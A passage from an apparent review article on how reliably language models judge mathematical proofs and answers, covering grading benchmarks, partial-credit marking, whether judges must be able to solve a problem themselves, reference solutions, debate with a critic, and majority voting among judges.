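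GPT-5.5 was more likely than the weaker judges to reject valid proofs. Kong and colleagues counted 95 such rejections and attributed 94 of them to excessive strictness, such as objecting to a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 112. The prompt may have encouraged GPT-5.5's strictness, because it told judges to be conservative about steps with too little justification.

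The labels are strict too. Under the scoring rules, a proof counts as invalid even if its only fault is recoverable, although the experts were told that such a fault doesn't necessarily invalidate a proof. A judge that forgives a notation slip can therefore be counted as missing an error. It isn't clear how many misses are like this. Among the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, Kong and colleagues classed 66% as having reasoning errors, mostly unsupported or false steps, and 22% as having structural errors, such as an incomplete argument.

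Kong and colleagues also trained their own judge, starting from Intern-S2-Preview-35B and using about 2,000 expert annotations. It checks each proof eight times and accepts the proof only if it passes every check. On 94 proofs held back from training, it reached a verdict-only balanced F1 of 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. Some of this lead may come from the reference solution the trained judge is normally given, which the judges in the table did not have.

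### Marks out of seven

Olympiad graders give partial credit, so a judge that can tell a sound proof from a flawed one may still misjudge how many marks to deduct for a flaw. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, built Trojan-Bench to test this. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors designed to lose particular marks, such as a logical gap or a misapplied theorem. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

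They compared graders using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four marks counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. The two experts' marks had a kappa of 0.76. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one mark of each other 85% of the time.

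None of the 20 models that Ospanov and colleagues tested agreed with the human grades that well. The table shows kappa for some of them when each model graded a solution 16 times and the researchers averaged the grades:

| Judge | With reference solution and marking scheme | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
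| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The best score was 0.69 when judges had both a reference solution and a marking scheme, and 0.53 when they had neither. No judge was given just one of the two, so we can't tell how much the reference solution contributed by itself. Some models did worse with the aids. Ospanov and colleagues think that smaller models treated the marking scheme as a checklist and awarded most of the points for each item. With both aids, GPT-4o graded about three marks too high on average.

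Trojan-Bench has only 48 solutions to six problems, so the difference of 0.07 between the best model and the experts could easily be due to chance. The difference of 0.23 without the aids is less likely to be. The errors were also planted and, like other planted errors, may not resemble natural ones.

### Grading as a bandit problem

Ospanov and colleagues tried to improve the grades with a method called MABGrader. It is based on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. In MABGrader, the eight possible grades, 0 to 7, take the place of the machines. A model first writes a justification for each grade. The same model, prompted as a referee, then rates the fairness of a grade and its justification from 1 to 5, and this rating serves as the payout.

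After trying every grade once, the algorithm repeatedly picks the grade g with the highest value of

m + c√(2 ln t / n),

where m is the average rating of g so far, n is the number of times the algorithm has picked g, t is the current round and c is a constant. The first term favours grades that have done well. The second favours grades with few ratings, whose averages are less certain. This way the referee spends most of its effort on the grades that are still in contention.

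The paper reports a 26.4% gain over ProofGrader, an earlier grading prompt, with a majority vote over 16 answers. That figure matches the average relative gain across four models. Kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.27 to 0.35 for Kimi K2.5. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four, it stayed at 0.66, below the 0.69 that the same model reached when the researchers averaged 16 grades. So the method helped weaker graders but didn't raise the best result. It also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which rarely exist for new mathematics.

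### How far do experts agree?

We can't expect a judge to agree with human graders much more than the graders agree with each other. The best evidence here of how closely graders agree on marks out of seven is the kappa of 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues had two experts grade another 50 solutions, this time with errors that a model had planted, and got a similar kappa of 0.78. Those experts never differed by more than one mark, but they gave the same mark only about half the time.

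Agreement is higher when graders only have to pass or fail a proof. Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90.4% from the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of model-written proofs with human verdicts. If two graders make mistakes independently and equally often, each is wrong about 5% of the time. Human error at that rate can't explain why GPT-5.5 gets roughly a quarter of Kong and colleagues' verdicts wrong, although experts may well disagree more often about proofs chosen for being hard to judge.

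Hard2Verify and QEDBench settle disagreements by review or by a third grader. This should make the final labels more reliable, but those labels don't show whether the experts initially agreed. The labels also aren't entirely independent of language models. Pandit and colleagues let annotators use models as aids, and Kong and colleagues showed annotators several model-written assessments of each proof with a warning not to trust them. If those assessments swayed any annotators, the labels would shift towards the models' judgments, and the judges would appear more accurate than they are.

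### Have judges improved?

The four benchmarks appeared within about a year, and it is tempting to read them as a trend. They measure different things:

| Benchmark | Proofs | Source of the errors | What the experts recorded | A leading judge's verdicts on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | 200 olympiad-level solutions | Three models from 2025 | Right or wrong, for each step | GPT-5 accepts 85.7% of correct solutions, rejects 93.7% of flawed ones |
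| QEDBench | Over 1,300 university proofs | Five models from 2025 | A score from 0 to 1 | GPT-5.2 Pro accepts about 91%, rejects 62.0% |
| AdvancedMathBench | 888 university proofs, screened for difficulty | Several strong models | Fatal and recoverable errors | GPT-5.5 accepts 78.9%, rejects 73.3% |
| Trojan-Bench | 48 olympiad solutions | The researchers | A mark from 0 to 7 | Not measured as pass or fail |

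(The 91% follows from GPT-5.2 Pro's overall pass rate and the share of flawed proofs it passed.)

Rejection rates in the last column depend heavily on the test, so the lower rates for OpenAI's newer models don't necessarily mean that they judge proofs worse than GPT-5 did. The same judge, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 79.7% of the flawed solutions in Hard2Verify but only 38.7% of the invalid proofs in AdvancedMathBench. For AdvancedMathBench, Kong and colleagues selected proofs that confuse a judge. Hard2Verify counts a solution as rejected if the judge objects to any of its steps, which gives the judge about nine chances to reject a typical solution.

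Scores on the same proofs give a better comparison. On AdvancedMathBench, GPT-5.5 beats GPT-5.2 by ten points on verdict-only balanced F1, which suggests real progress within one model family. But Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, does no better on this benchmark than gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025. Like the weak judges on Hard2Verify, it accepts most invalid proofs (62.1%) along with nearly all valid ones (96.4%).

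## How capable must the judge be?

A newer model isn't always a better judge, and how capable a judge must be depends on the kind of problem. For some problems, checking an answer is easier than finding it, so a modest model could supervise a stronger one. For others, a judge can't grade what it couldn't have solved itself.

### When checking is easier than solving

To check a completed Sudoku grid, a judge only has to confirm that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once, while filling in the grid can take a long search. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same argument to chains of reasoning: testing whether a proposed sequence of deductions is coherent is easier than discovering the sequence.

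A model can even learn to check solutions to a problem without learning to solve it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained Pythia-1B, a small model, on routes through networks of points. Some routes visited every point once and returned to the start, and others didn't. The model learned to tell the two kinds apart but not to produce a correct route itself.

Checking the answer to the baker's problem, by contrast, takes the same work as solving it, because a judge has to multiply 6 by 12 and subtract 20 to confirm 52. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine tasks and measured how much the answers improved when a judge filtered them. The gains were larger for Sudoku, a logic puzzle called 3SAT and two sets of mathematics problems than for matrix multiplication and for questions about science, social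 science and common sense. Lu and colleagues reason that checking a matrix product offers no shortcut over computing it, and that checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as recalling it. The claim about facts may be too strong, because a judge may recognize a name that it wouldn't have come up with. *The Future of Facts* (2026) draws on cognitive science research that distinguishes remembering a name from picking it out of a list.

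Checking can also be harder than solving. A question with many acceptable answers may be easy to answer, but the judge has to decide whether borderline answers are acceptable. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares answering a question to throwing a dart at a board. A bigger board is easier to hit, but its exact edge may still be hard to define. AdvancedMathBench contains many borderline cases.

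Intermediate steps can be hard to judge even when the final answer is easy to check. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this with a circuit of logic gates, where the task is to set the inputs so that the output is on. Anyone can check a complete setting by running the circuit. But to judge a step that fixes only one input, the judge has to know whether some setting of the remaining inputs would still turn the output on. This question is NP-complete, so nobody has a fast general method for answering it, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Similarly, placing a 7 in a half-filled Sudoku can break no rule and still make the grid impossible to finish.

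In that proof, a step is "good" if it can still lead to a solution, which is roughly what Math-Shepherd's scores estimate. Checking whether a step follows from the lines above it is usually a more local task. Even this check is harder for proofs in ordinary prose, because writers leave out steps they consider routine. The judge then has to do part of the solving to fill them in.

### Fifteen models judging one another

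Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how solving and judging are related. They used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, as both generators and judges. The problems came from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 that call for reasoning about a text or a scientific question. The researchers had each model answer every problem 64 times to estimate its success rate, and measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across models. Each judge then assessed eight answers per problem from each model, half of them correct where possible, without a reference solution.

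Judges accepted a larger share of correct answers on easier problems, but their rejection of wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a judge that gets a hard problem wrong will reject a correct solution to it. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five colours of ball. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up matching with probability 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the right colour. The generator got this right, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, calculated 1/5 and rejected the solution. In 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake, according to labels from another model, GPT-4.1-mini.

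Some of the other false alarms may not be mistakes. Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct, so they counted a false alarm when a judge objected to bad reasoning behind a right answer. ProcessBench found that such solutions become more common as problems get harder, so part of the drop in acceptance could come from judges that were right to object.

A judge that grades multiple-choice questions by solving them and comparing answers can do worse than guessing. This is the clearest case in which a judge can't grade problems it can't solve. Suppose there are three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It will reject every correct solution and accept the half of the wrong solutions that match its own choice, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. Zhou and colleagues saw scores below 50% on hard problems in their natural-language set, which included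 questions with three options.

The generator's strength mainly affected how well wrong answers were judged. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. For this comparison, Zhou and colleagues kept only problems that every generator got wrong at least once and sampled one wrong solution per generator for each problem, so the difference doesn't arise from the stronger model failing on harder problems.

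They illustrate the effect with a problem in which Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The answer is 13/18, because the sum is even if both pick odd primes (25 of 36 cases) or both pick 2 (one case). Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly but then added in the odd sums too and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o left out the case where both pick 2, made no other error and answered 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that solution and repeated the false claim that both numbers must be odd.

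A larger check supports this explanation. GPT-4.1-mini searched nearly 99,000 wrong solutions for self-contradictions, basic errors and missing final answers, and found fewer of these in the work of stronger generators. Two judges that reasoned at length before giving a verdict, and the much larger Qwen3-235B, also found stronger generators' errors harder to catch.

### Does a better solver make a better judge?

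Averaged over all problems, the models that solved more also judged better, but the relation depended on difficulty. It was most nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty, with a correlation above 0.9, though judging accuracy rose much more slowly than the share of problems solved. On mathematics problems that the models solved 40 to 50% of the time on average, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and had a balanced accuracy of about 75% as a judge, while a model that solved about 50% reached about 70%.

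On harder mathematics problems, which the models solved 20 to 30% of the time, the judges' accuracy levelled off. Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of these problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70% as judges. Zhou and colleagues infer that a judge's verdicts improve only after it passes a threshold, where it can solve such problems fairly reliably. This is plausible, but no model in the study passed the supposed threshold, so the results don't show whether verdicts improve beyond it.

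On the easiest problems, the ability to solve them no longer distinguished good judges from bad ones. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of these problems, but their scores as judges differed by about 10 points. The problem about primes suggests that this is because judges don't always use their ability to solve a problem. Qwen2.5-72B found 13/18 when the solution it was judging contradicted itself, but didn't use that ability when it judged GPT-4o's tidier solution.

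All fifteen models are now old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how current judges perform. The comparison between generators matters more, because developers now want to check the work of very strong generators.

### A worse filter can leave better answers

Developers often use a judge as a filter, keeping the answers that it accepts and discarding the rest. If the generator is right with probability p, and the judge accepts a share A of correct answers and rejects a share R of wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are correct is

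pA / (pA + (1 − p)(1 − R)).

Suppose a generator improves from 60% to 90% correct, and its remaining errors become so much subtler that the judge rejects only 50% of them instead of 80%. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers throughout. Out of 100 answers:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 54 of 60 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 40 | 5 of 10 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 87.1% | 94.2% |
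| Improvement over no filtering | 27.1 points | 4.2 points |

Each wrong answer is now two and a half times as likely to be accepted, but there are so few wrong answers that a larger share of the accepted answers is correct. That share would be larger than before even if the judge accepted every wrong answer, since 81 of the 91 accepted answers, or 89%, would be correct. A high success rate after filtering therefore doesn't show that the judge can tell correct answers from wrong ones.

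Lu and colleagues call the last row of the table *verifier gain*. They found that it predicts how much a generator improves when it keeps trying until a judge accepts an answer. In this example, the judge's rejections also become less informative, because 32 of 38 are real errors before the improvement but only 5 of 14 are afterwards.

Real filters behave similarly. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter the answers of Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. The gap between the two generators shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5, because GPT-4o caught more of the weaker model's errors. Across all problems in a domain, filtering closed less of the gap, usually 30 to 50%.

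Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as a filter. The smaller model did about as well as GPT-4o mainly with strong generators and on the easiest and hardest problems, where neither judge improved the answers by more than about 10 points.

How well a judge filters answers also depends on which model wrote them. In Lu and colleagues' tests, better solvers were more accurate judges overall, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in their family. The more a generator's solutions resembled the judge's own, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. Reasoning models gained least from judging themselves, perhaps because they had already checked their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from DeepSeek's models, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama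 3 and Qwen2.5. A developer with a strong generator may therefore get better results from a judge in another family than from a second call to the same model.

### Small models without a reference solution

Most of these tasks have short final answers, but *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) examines how capable a judge must be to assess whole proofs. The study compared two frontier models (the most advanced commercial ones), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models, gpt-oss (20B and 120B) and Qwen3.5 (35B and 122B). The proofs were model-written answers to olympiad-level problems, taken from three collections with human grades. The judges saw no reference solution or marking scheme.

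Balanced accuracy, averaged over the collections and three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompt could matter more than the model. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because it pushed judges towards rejecting correct proofs.

The smaller models lagged further behind in self-consistency, by up to about 25 points. Naik and colleagues measured this by giving each judge the same proof and prompt three times and counting how often all three verdicts agreed. The test is demanding, since a judge that accepts a given proof 80% of the time will give three matching verdicts on it only 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a judge that accepts every proof is perfectly consistent. But when a judge is inconsistent, the single verdict a user sees depends partly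 on chance.

The smaller models were less accurate than the frontier models mostly because they missed more errors. Their miss rate was 13.3 points higher on average, while the false alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. Naik and colleagues describe two typical failures. In one, gpt-oss-120b restated an invalid argument about inequalities and approved it. In the other, it made up a proof's missing justification and then treated the proof as complete. Other judges have responded similarly to proofs with deleted steps.

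To find out whether the smaller models lacked the mathematics or just weren't applying it, Naik and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code search for better prompts. It worked with 200 proofs, 140 of them flawed. GPT-5 mini had used a reference solution to describe the error in each flawed proof. The search produced 12 prompts, each using a different method to find errors. One has the judge look for simple counterexamples to each stated lemma. Another has the judge repair the proof, then reject it if it needed any repairs, so that the judge's habit of filling gaps helps detect them.

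gpt-oss-120b found the right error in all but 3 of the 140 flawed proofs with at least one of the prompts. With the strictest prompt alone, it found 108. So the model can recognize most of the errors when given the right prompt, but it isn't yet a usable judge. Someone who didn't already know the error would have to decide which of 12 verdicts to believe, and with some of the prompts the model rejected more than a third of correct proofs.

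Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search for a set of prompts that would also accept good proofs. The resulting method calls the model 12 times per proof, five times with one general prompt and seven with specialized ones, and accepts the proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are favourable. On ProofBench, one of the three collections, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. (The 9.7-point gain in accuracy is slightly larger than the maximum of 9.1% given in the paper's abstract.) The improvement seems to come from asking separate questions, since repeating the best single prompt 12 times didn't work as well and merging all the instructions into one long prompt gave about the same accuracy as an ordinary prompt.

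The conclusion that frontier models aren't essential for judging proofs needs some qualification. The search used proofs from IMO-GradingBench, so the gains on the other two collections are better evidence. The frontier models also weren't tested with the 12-call method, which might have improved them too. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120b with the full set of prompts still missed 14% of flawed proofs, while GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort missed 5% with an ordinary prompt. The smaller model made up for this with fewer false alarms, but that helps little when the main goal is to avoid accepting flawed proofs.

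### Cheap judges with a reference solution

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, made the judges' task easier. Every judge saw a correct reference solution and a general grading scale, though not the marking scheme for the particular problem. A proof passed if it got at least 6 marks out of 7. These are the results on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench:

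| Judge | Agreement with human verdict | Kappa | Cost of 200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Majority of the three cheap judges | 85.5% | 0.67 | $1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (default effort) | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | $0.71 |
| Rejecting everything | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

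Grayzel tested whether the cheap judges were at least five points worse than the frontier models. The agreement rate of gpt-oss-120b was 2 points above that of Claude Opus 4.7, with a 90% confidence interval from 2 points below to 6 points above, so a deficit of five points is unlikely. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the panel of three also passed this test, but Gemma-4-31B was measurably worse. The sample is too small to rank the top judges. The score for gpt-oss-120b was the best of four runs that averaged 85.1%, but using the averages doesn't change the conclusion. Grayzel ran the frontier models only once, so how much their scores vary between runs is unknown.

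Combining the cheap judges didn't give a clear gain in overall agreement. It did let Grayzel choose which kind of mistake to reduce. On all 1,000 proofs in the benchmark, which only the cheap judges graded, the results were as follows (the middle column follows from the other two and the number of proofs that passed):

| Rule for accepting a proof | Good proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Accepted proofs that were good |
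|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B accepts | 95.3% | 72% | 64.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b accepts | 88.9% | 82% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepts | 81.2% | 90% | 81.5% |
| At least two of the three accept | 91.2% | 84% | 74.4% |
| All three accept | 77.7% | 93% | 85.5% |

The unanimous rule is safer when accepting a flawed proof does more harm than rejecting a good one, and the majority rule is better when the reverse is true. Grayzel predicted that the unanimous rule would have higher agreement on the 600 proofs not used in choosing the method, but the two rules tied at 87.3%. On those proofs and on ProofBench, the unanimous rule again accepted fewer flawed proofs and rejected more good ones than the majority rule. The ranking of the individual judges changed, with Gemma-4-31B going from worst of the three on IMO-GradingBench to best on ProofBench, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from best to worst. A developer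 who picks one cheap judge because of its score on a single benchmark therefore risks getting one that does poorly on other proofs.

Many of the panel's remaining mistakes were on borderline proofs. Of the 45 flawed proofs that all three judges accepted, 32 had a human mark of 4 or 5. The judges could only answer 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round such a proof down to 1 or up to 6, which is a pass. When GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades, it agreed with the human 22 times and with the panel 18 times.

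### Why the weak judges did so badly elsewhere

These results seem to conflict with those from the proof benchmarks where judges had no reference solution. In Grayzel's test, where judges had one, gpt-oss-120b rejected about 82% of the flawed proofs, more than twice its rate on AdvancedMathBench. The reference solution is an obvious explanation, because it lets a judge spot an error without first solving the problem. Grayzel gives this as the reason the test didn't show the gap that Naik and colleagues found.

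The reference is probably only part of the explanation. Kong and colleagues chose proofs that were hard to judge and came from university mathematics instead of olympiads. Reasoning effort also matters. Grayzel ran gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting. In an earlier sample, the model agreed with the human verdicts 84% of the time at that setting and 72% at the lowest. Naik and colleagues found that their smaller models judged better with more reasoning. Neither study ran the same judge with and without a reference, so neither can separate these effects.

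On Trojan-Bench, some models graded worse when they had both a reference solution and a marking scheme. Grayzel's judges never saw a marking scheme and only had to get the pass or fail decision right, which may be why cheap models performed well.

A judge can also be cheap without being weak. Grayzel's cheap judges cost little per verdict, but they are capable models that reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest agreement with human markers on Trojan-Bench. GPT-4.1, one of the weak judges on Hard2Verify, answers without reasoning at length.

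To grade olympiad proofs pass-or-fail against a reference solution, a judge must be able to follow both arguments and decide whether a difference between them matters. Good open models can do this, and paying for a frontier model seems to improve the grading little. The case for cheap judges is weaker for giving partial marks. In Grayzel's sample of 200, the frontier models' rankings of proofs by quality were slightly closer to the humans' rankings, although the cheap judges did about as well on the full benchmark.

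Without a reference, the judge must be able to solve most of the problem itself, and it must look for errors even when the solution reads smoothly. Specialized prompts can partly make up for a judge's failure to look for errors, but they can't be expected to make up for an inability to solve the problem. None of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested was a reliable judge on problems it usually got wrong. The judge needs to be more capable when the generator is stronger, because a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to see.

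Judges that are cheap to run are therefore best suited to benchmarks and to training on problems with known solutions. A new result has no reference solution to compare it with, and it probably comes from a strong model, so the judge has to find subtle errors in work it might not have been able to produce itself.

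## What help makes a judge more reliable?

A judge that can't solve a problem may still be able to judge a solution with help. It can compare the solution with a known correct one, read a critic's objections, vote with other judges, or have a proof-checking program check the steps.

### Comparing with a known solution

A judge with a reference solution has to decide whether two texts agree, which is easier than deciding from scratch whether one of them is right. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much easier. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions. Human experts marked a response wrong if any part of it was wrong, and five of the models then judged the same responses. The table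 shows their agreement with the experts, measured by kappa:

| Judge | Could answer the question: no reference | Could answer: expert reference | Couldn't answer: no reference | Couldn't answer: own answer as reference | Couldn't answer: expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
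| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, no judge did much better than chance on questions it had answered wrongly itself. An expert's reference raised agreement to between 0.56 and 0.81 on those questions. Qwen 2.5 7B with a reference agreed with the experts more than the much larger GPT-4o did without one. Current models could answer more of the questions, but the same problem should reappear on any they can't answer.

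Having the judge write its own reference is a poor substitute. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct one of two responses, its kappa on questions it couldn't answer fell from 0.30 with no reference to 0.16 with its own. A judge that has written a wrong answer will tend to prefer the response that makes the same mistake.

The professionals who wrote the expert references spent about an hour writing, cleaning up and verifying each question and answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that a person can instead confirm a reference written by a model. Average kappa was 0.61 with confirmed GPT-4o references, compared with 0.69 with expert references and 0.46 with no reference. But they could only run this comparison on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, and there may be no correct draft to confirm for the questions where a judge most needs help.

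Someone has to check that the reference is correct. Of the 40 references that came with the older benchmark, all written by GPT-4, 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. Krumdick and colleagues tested the effect of bad references by editing correct ones to end in a wrong answer while keeping their style. Average kappa dropped to 0.21, below the 0.46 for no reference, mostly because judges rejected correct responses. References taken from unrelated questions did not cause a similar drop. The drop partly reflects judges following instructions, since a judge told to grade against a wrong reference should reject correct answers. Judges occasionally identified the reference as wrong and overruled it.

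Even a correct reference could mislead a judge if a valid solution uses a different method. The reference for the baker's problem multiplies 6 by 12 and subtracts 20. Another solution might treat the 20 rolls as one full tray plus 8, leaving five trays minus 8 rolls, or 60 − 8 = 52. A judge that looks for "72" line by line won't find it. Krumdick and colleagues didn't test this, because they chose questions with unambiguous answers. In Grayzel's results on olympiad proofs, gpt-oss-120b accepted 88.9% of the good proofs when given a reference, so it rejected at most about 11% of them for using a different method. The number of good proofs that used a different method is unknown, and the error rate on those alone could be much higher.

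### Hearing objections

A critic can help a judge when no reference answer is available. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a setup in which one copy of a strong model proposes a solution and argues for it. A second copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons. A weaker model reads the exchange and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

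The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each ARC puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for finding correct solutions and one for finding wrong ones.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Wrong solutions accepted, consultancy → debate (share of all verdicts) | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked itself, consultancy → debate |
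|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

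Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no measurable difference in the last two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic. In one case, a program printed 4 instead of 1 when the input was 0. The critic pointed to that input, but the gpt-oss judge approved the program, wrongly stating that it handles 0 as a special case.

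Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate needs a critic better than the judge and a judge who checks the critic's claims. The experiment had only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so it can't show that both are necessary.

Debate helps a stronger judge much less. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the 35B judge, the score under consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while the score under debate barely changed, from 83.3 to 83.7. The gain from debate therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt also cut the gain, to 7.3 points. So part of the gain in the table came from making up for a judge that was too weak or badly prompted.

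Continuing the debate past the critic's first statement added almost nothing. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges that saw only that statement reached the same verdict as judges that saw the whole debate on 94 to 99% of tasks. On the ARC puzzles with Claude models, stopping there would cut the cost of a verdict from about $1.55 to $0.76, compared with $0.43 for judging the finished solution without a critique.

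#### The errors that remain

In 89 to 100% of the cases where judges accepted a wrong solution to an ARC puzzle, they had checked the solution against the proposer's rule without testing whether the rule was right. In one puzzle, the proposer claimed that the output consists of four quarters, each a copy or mirror image of the input. The judge accepted the proposed grid because it fitted this description, but didn't check the description against the puzzle's own examples, one of which contradicts it. In the debate on the same puzzle, the critic objected that the outputs never contain the input twice, but later dropped the point. The judge still checked the objection against all five examples and rejected the solution.

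The 89 to 100% range is based on Claude Opus's labels of the judges' reasoning, which no person checked, so the exact figures may be off. Something similar happened with mathematical solutions, where a judge accepted GPT-4o's incomplete list of cases and repeated its false claim.

Critics, too, had usually adopted the proposer's framing when they endorsed a wrong solution, in 85 to 100% of the cases reviewed. This isn't surprising, since the critic and the proposer were the same model. A critic from another model family might do better. Critics also objected to correct solutions, in under 2% of the ARC debates but in 3 to 11% of the programming debates, often after tracing the program incorrectly. A judge that can't run the program may believe the incorrect trace.

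All of these verdicts were about whether the solution was right, and a critic can endorse a right answer for bad reasons. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of the main experiments partly because of this. In one of their trial debates, the critic approved a correct final number after accepting the key step of the argument without checking it.

### Asking several judges

Suppose three judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of solutions, and we take a majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the vote is wrong when two or three of them err, which happens in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of cases, just over half the error rate of a single judge.

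Now suppose that one solution in ten contains a trap that fools all three judges, and that on the others each judge errs independently one time in nine. Each judge is still wrong 20% of the time. At the other extreme, the three judges could make exactly the same mistakes:

| | Independent mistakes | Some shared traps | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judge is wrong | 20% | 20% | 20% |
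| The majority is wrong | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are right | 98.5% | 86.2% | 80% |
| Effective number of judges | 3 | 1.6 | 1 |

When judges make some of the same mistakes, a majority vote becomes moderately less reliable and a unanimous verdict much less reliable. The share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong rises from about 1 in 65 with independent judges to 1 in 7.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula for the last row. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

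k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

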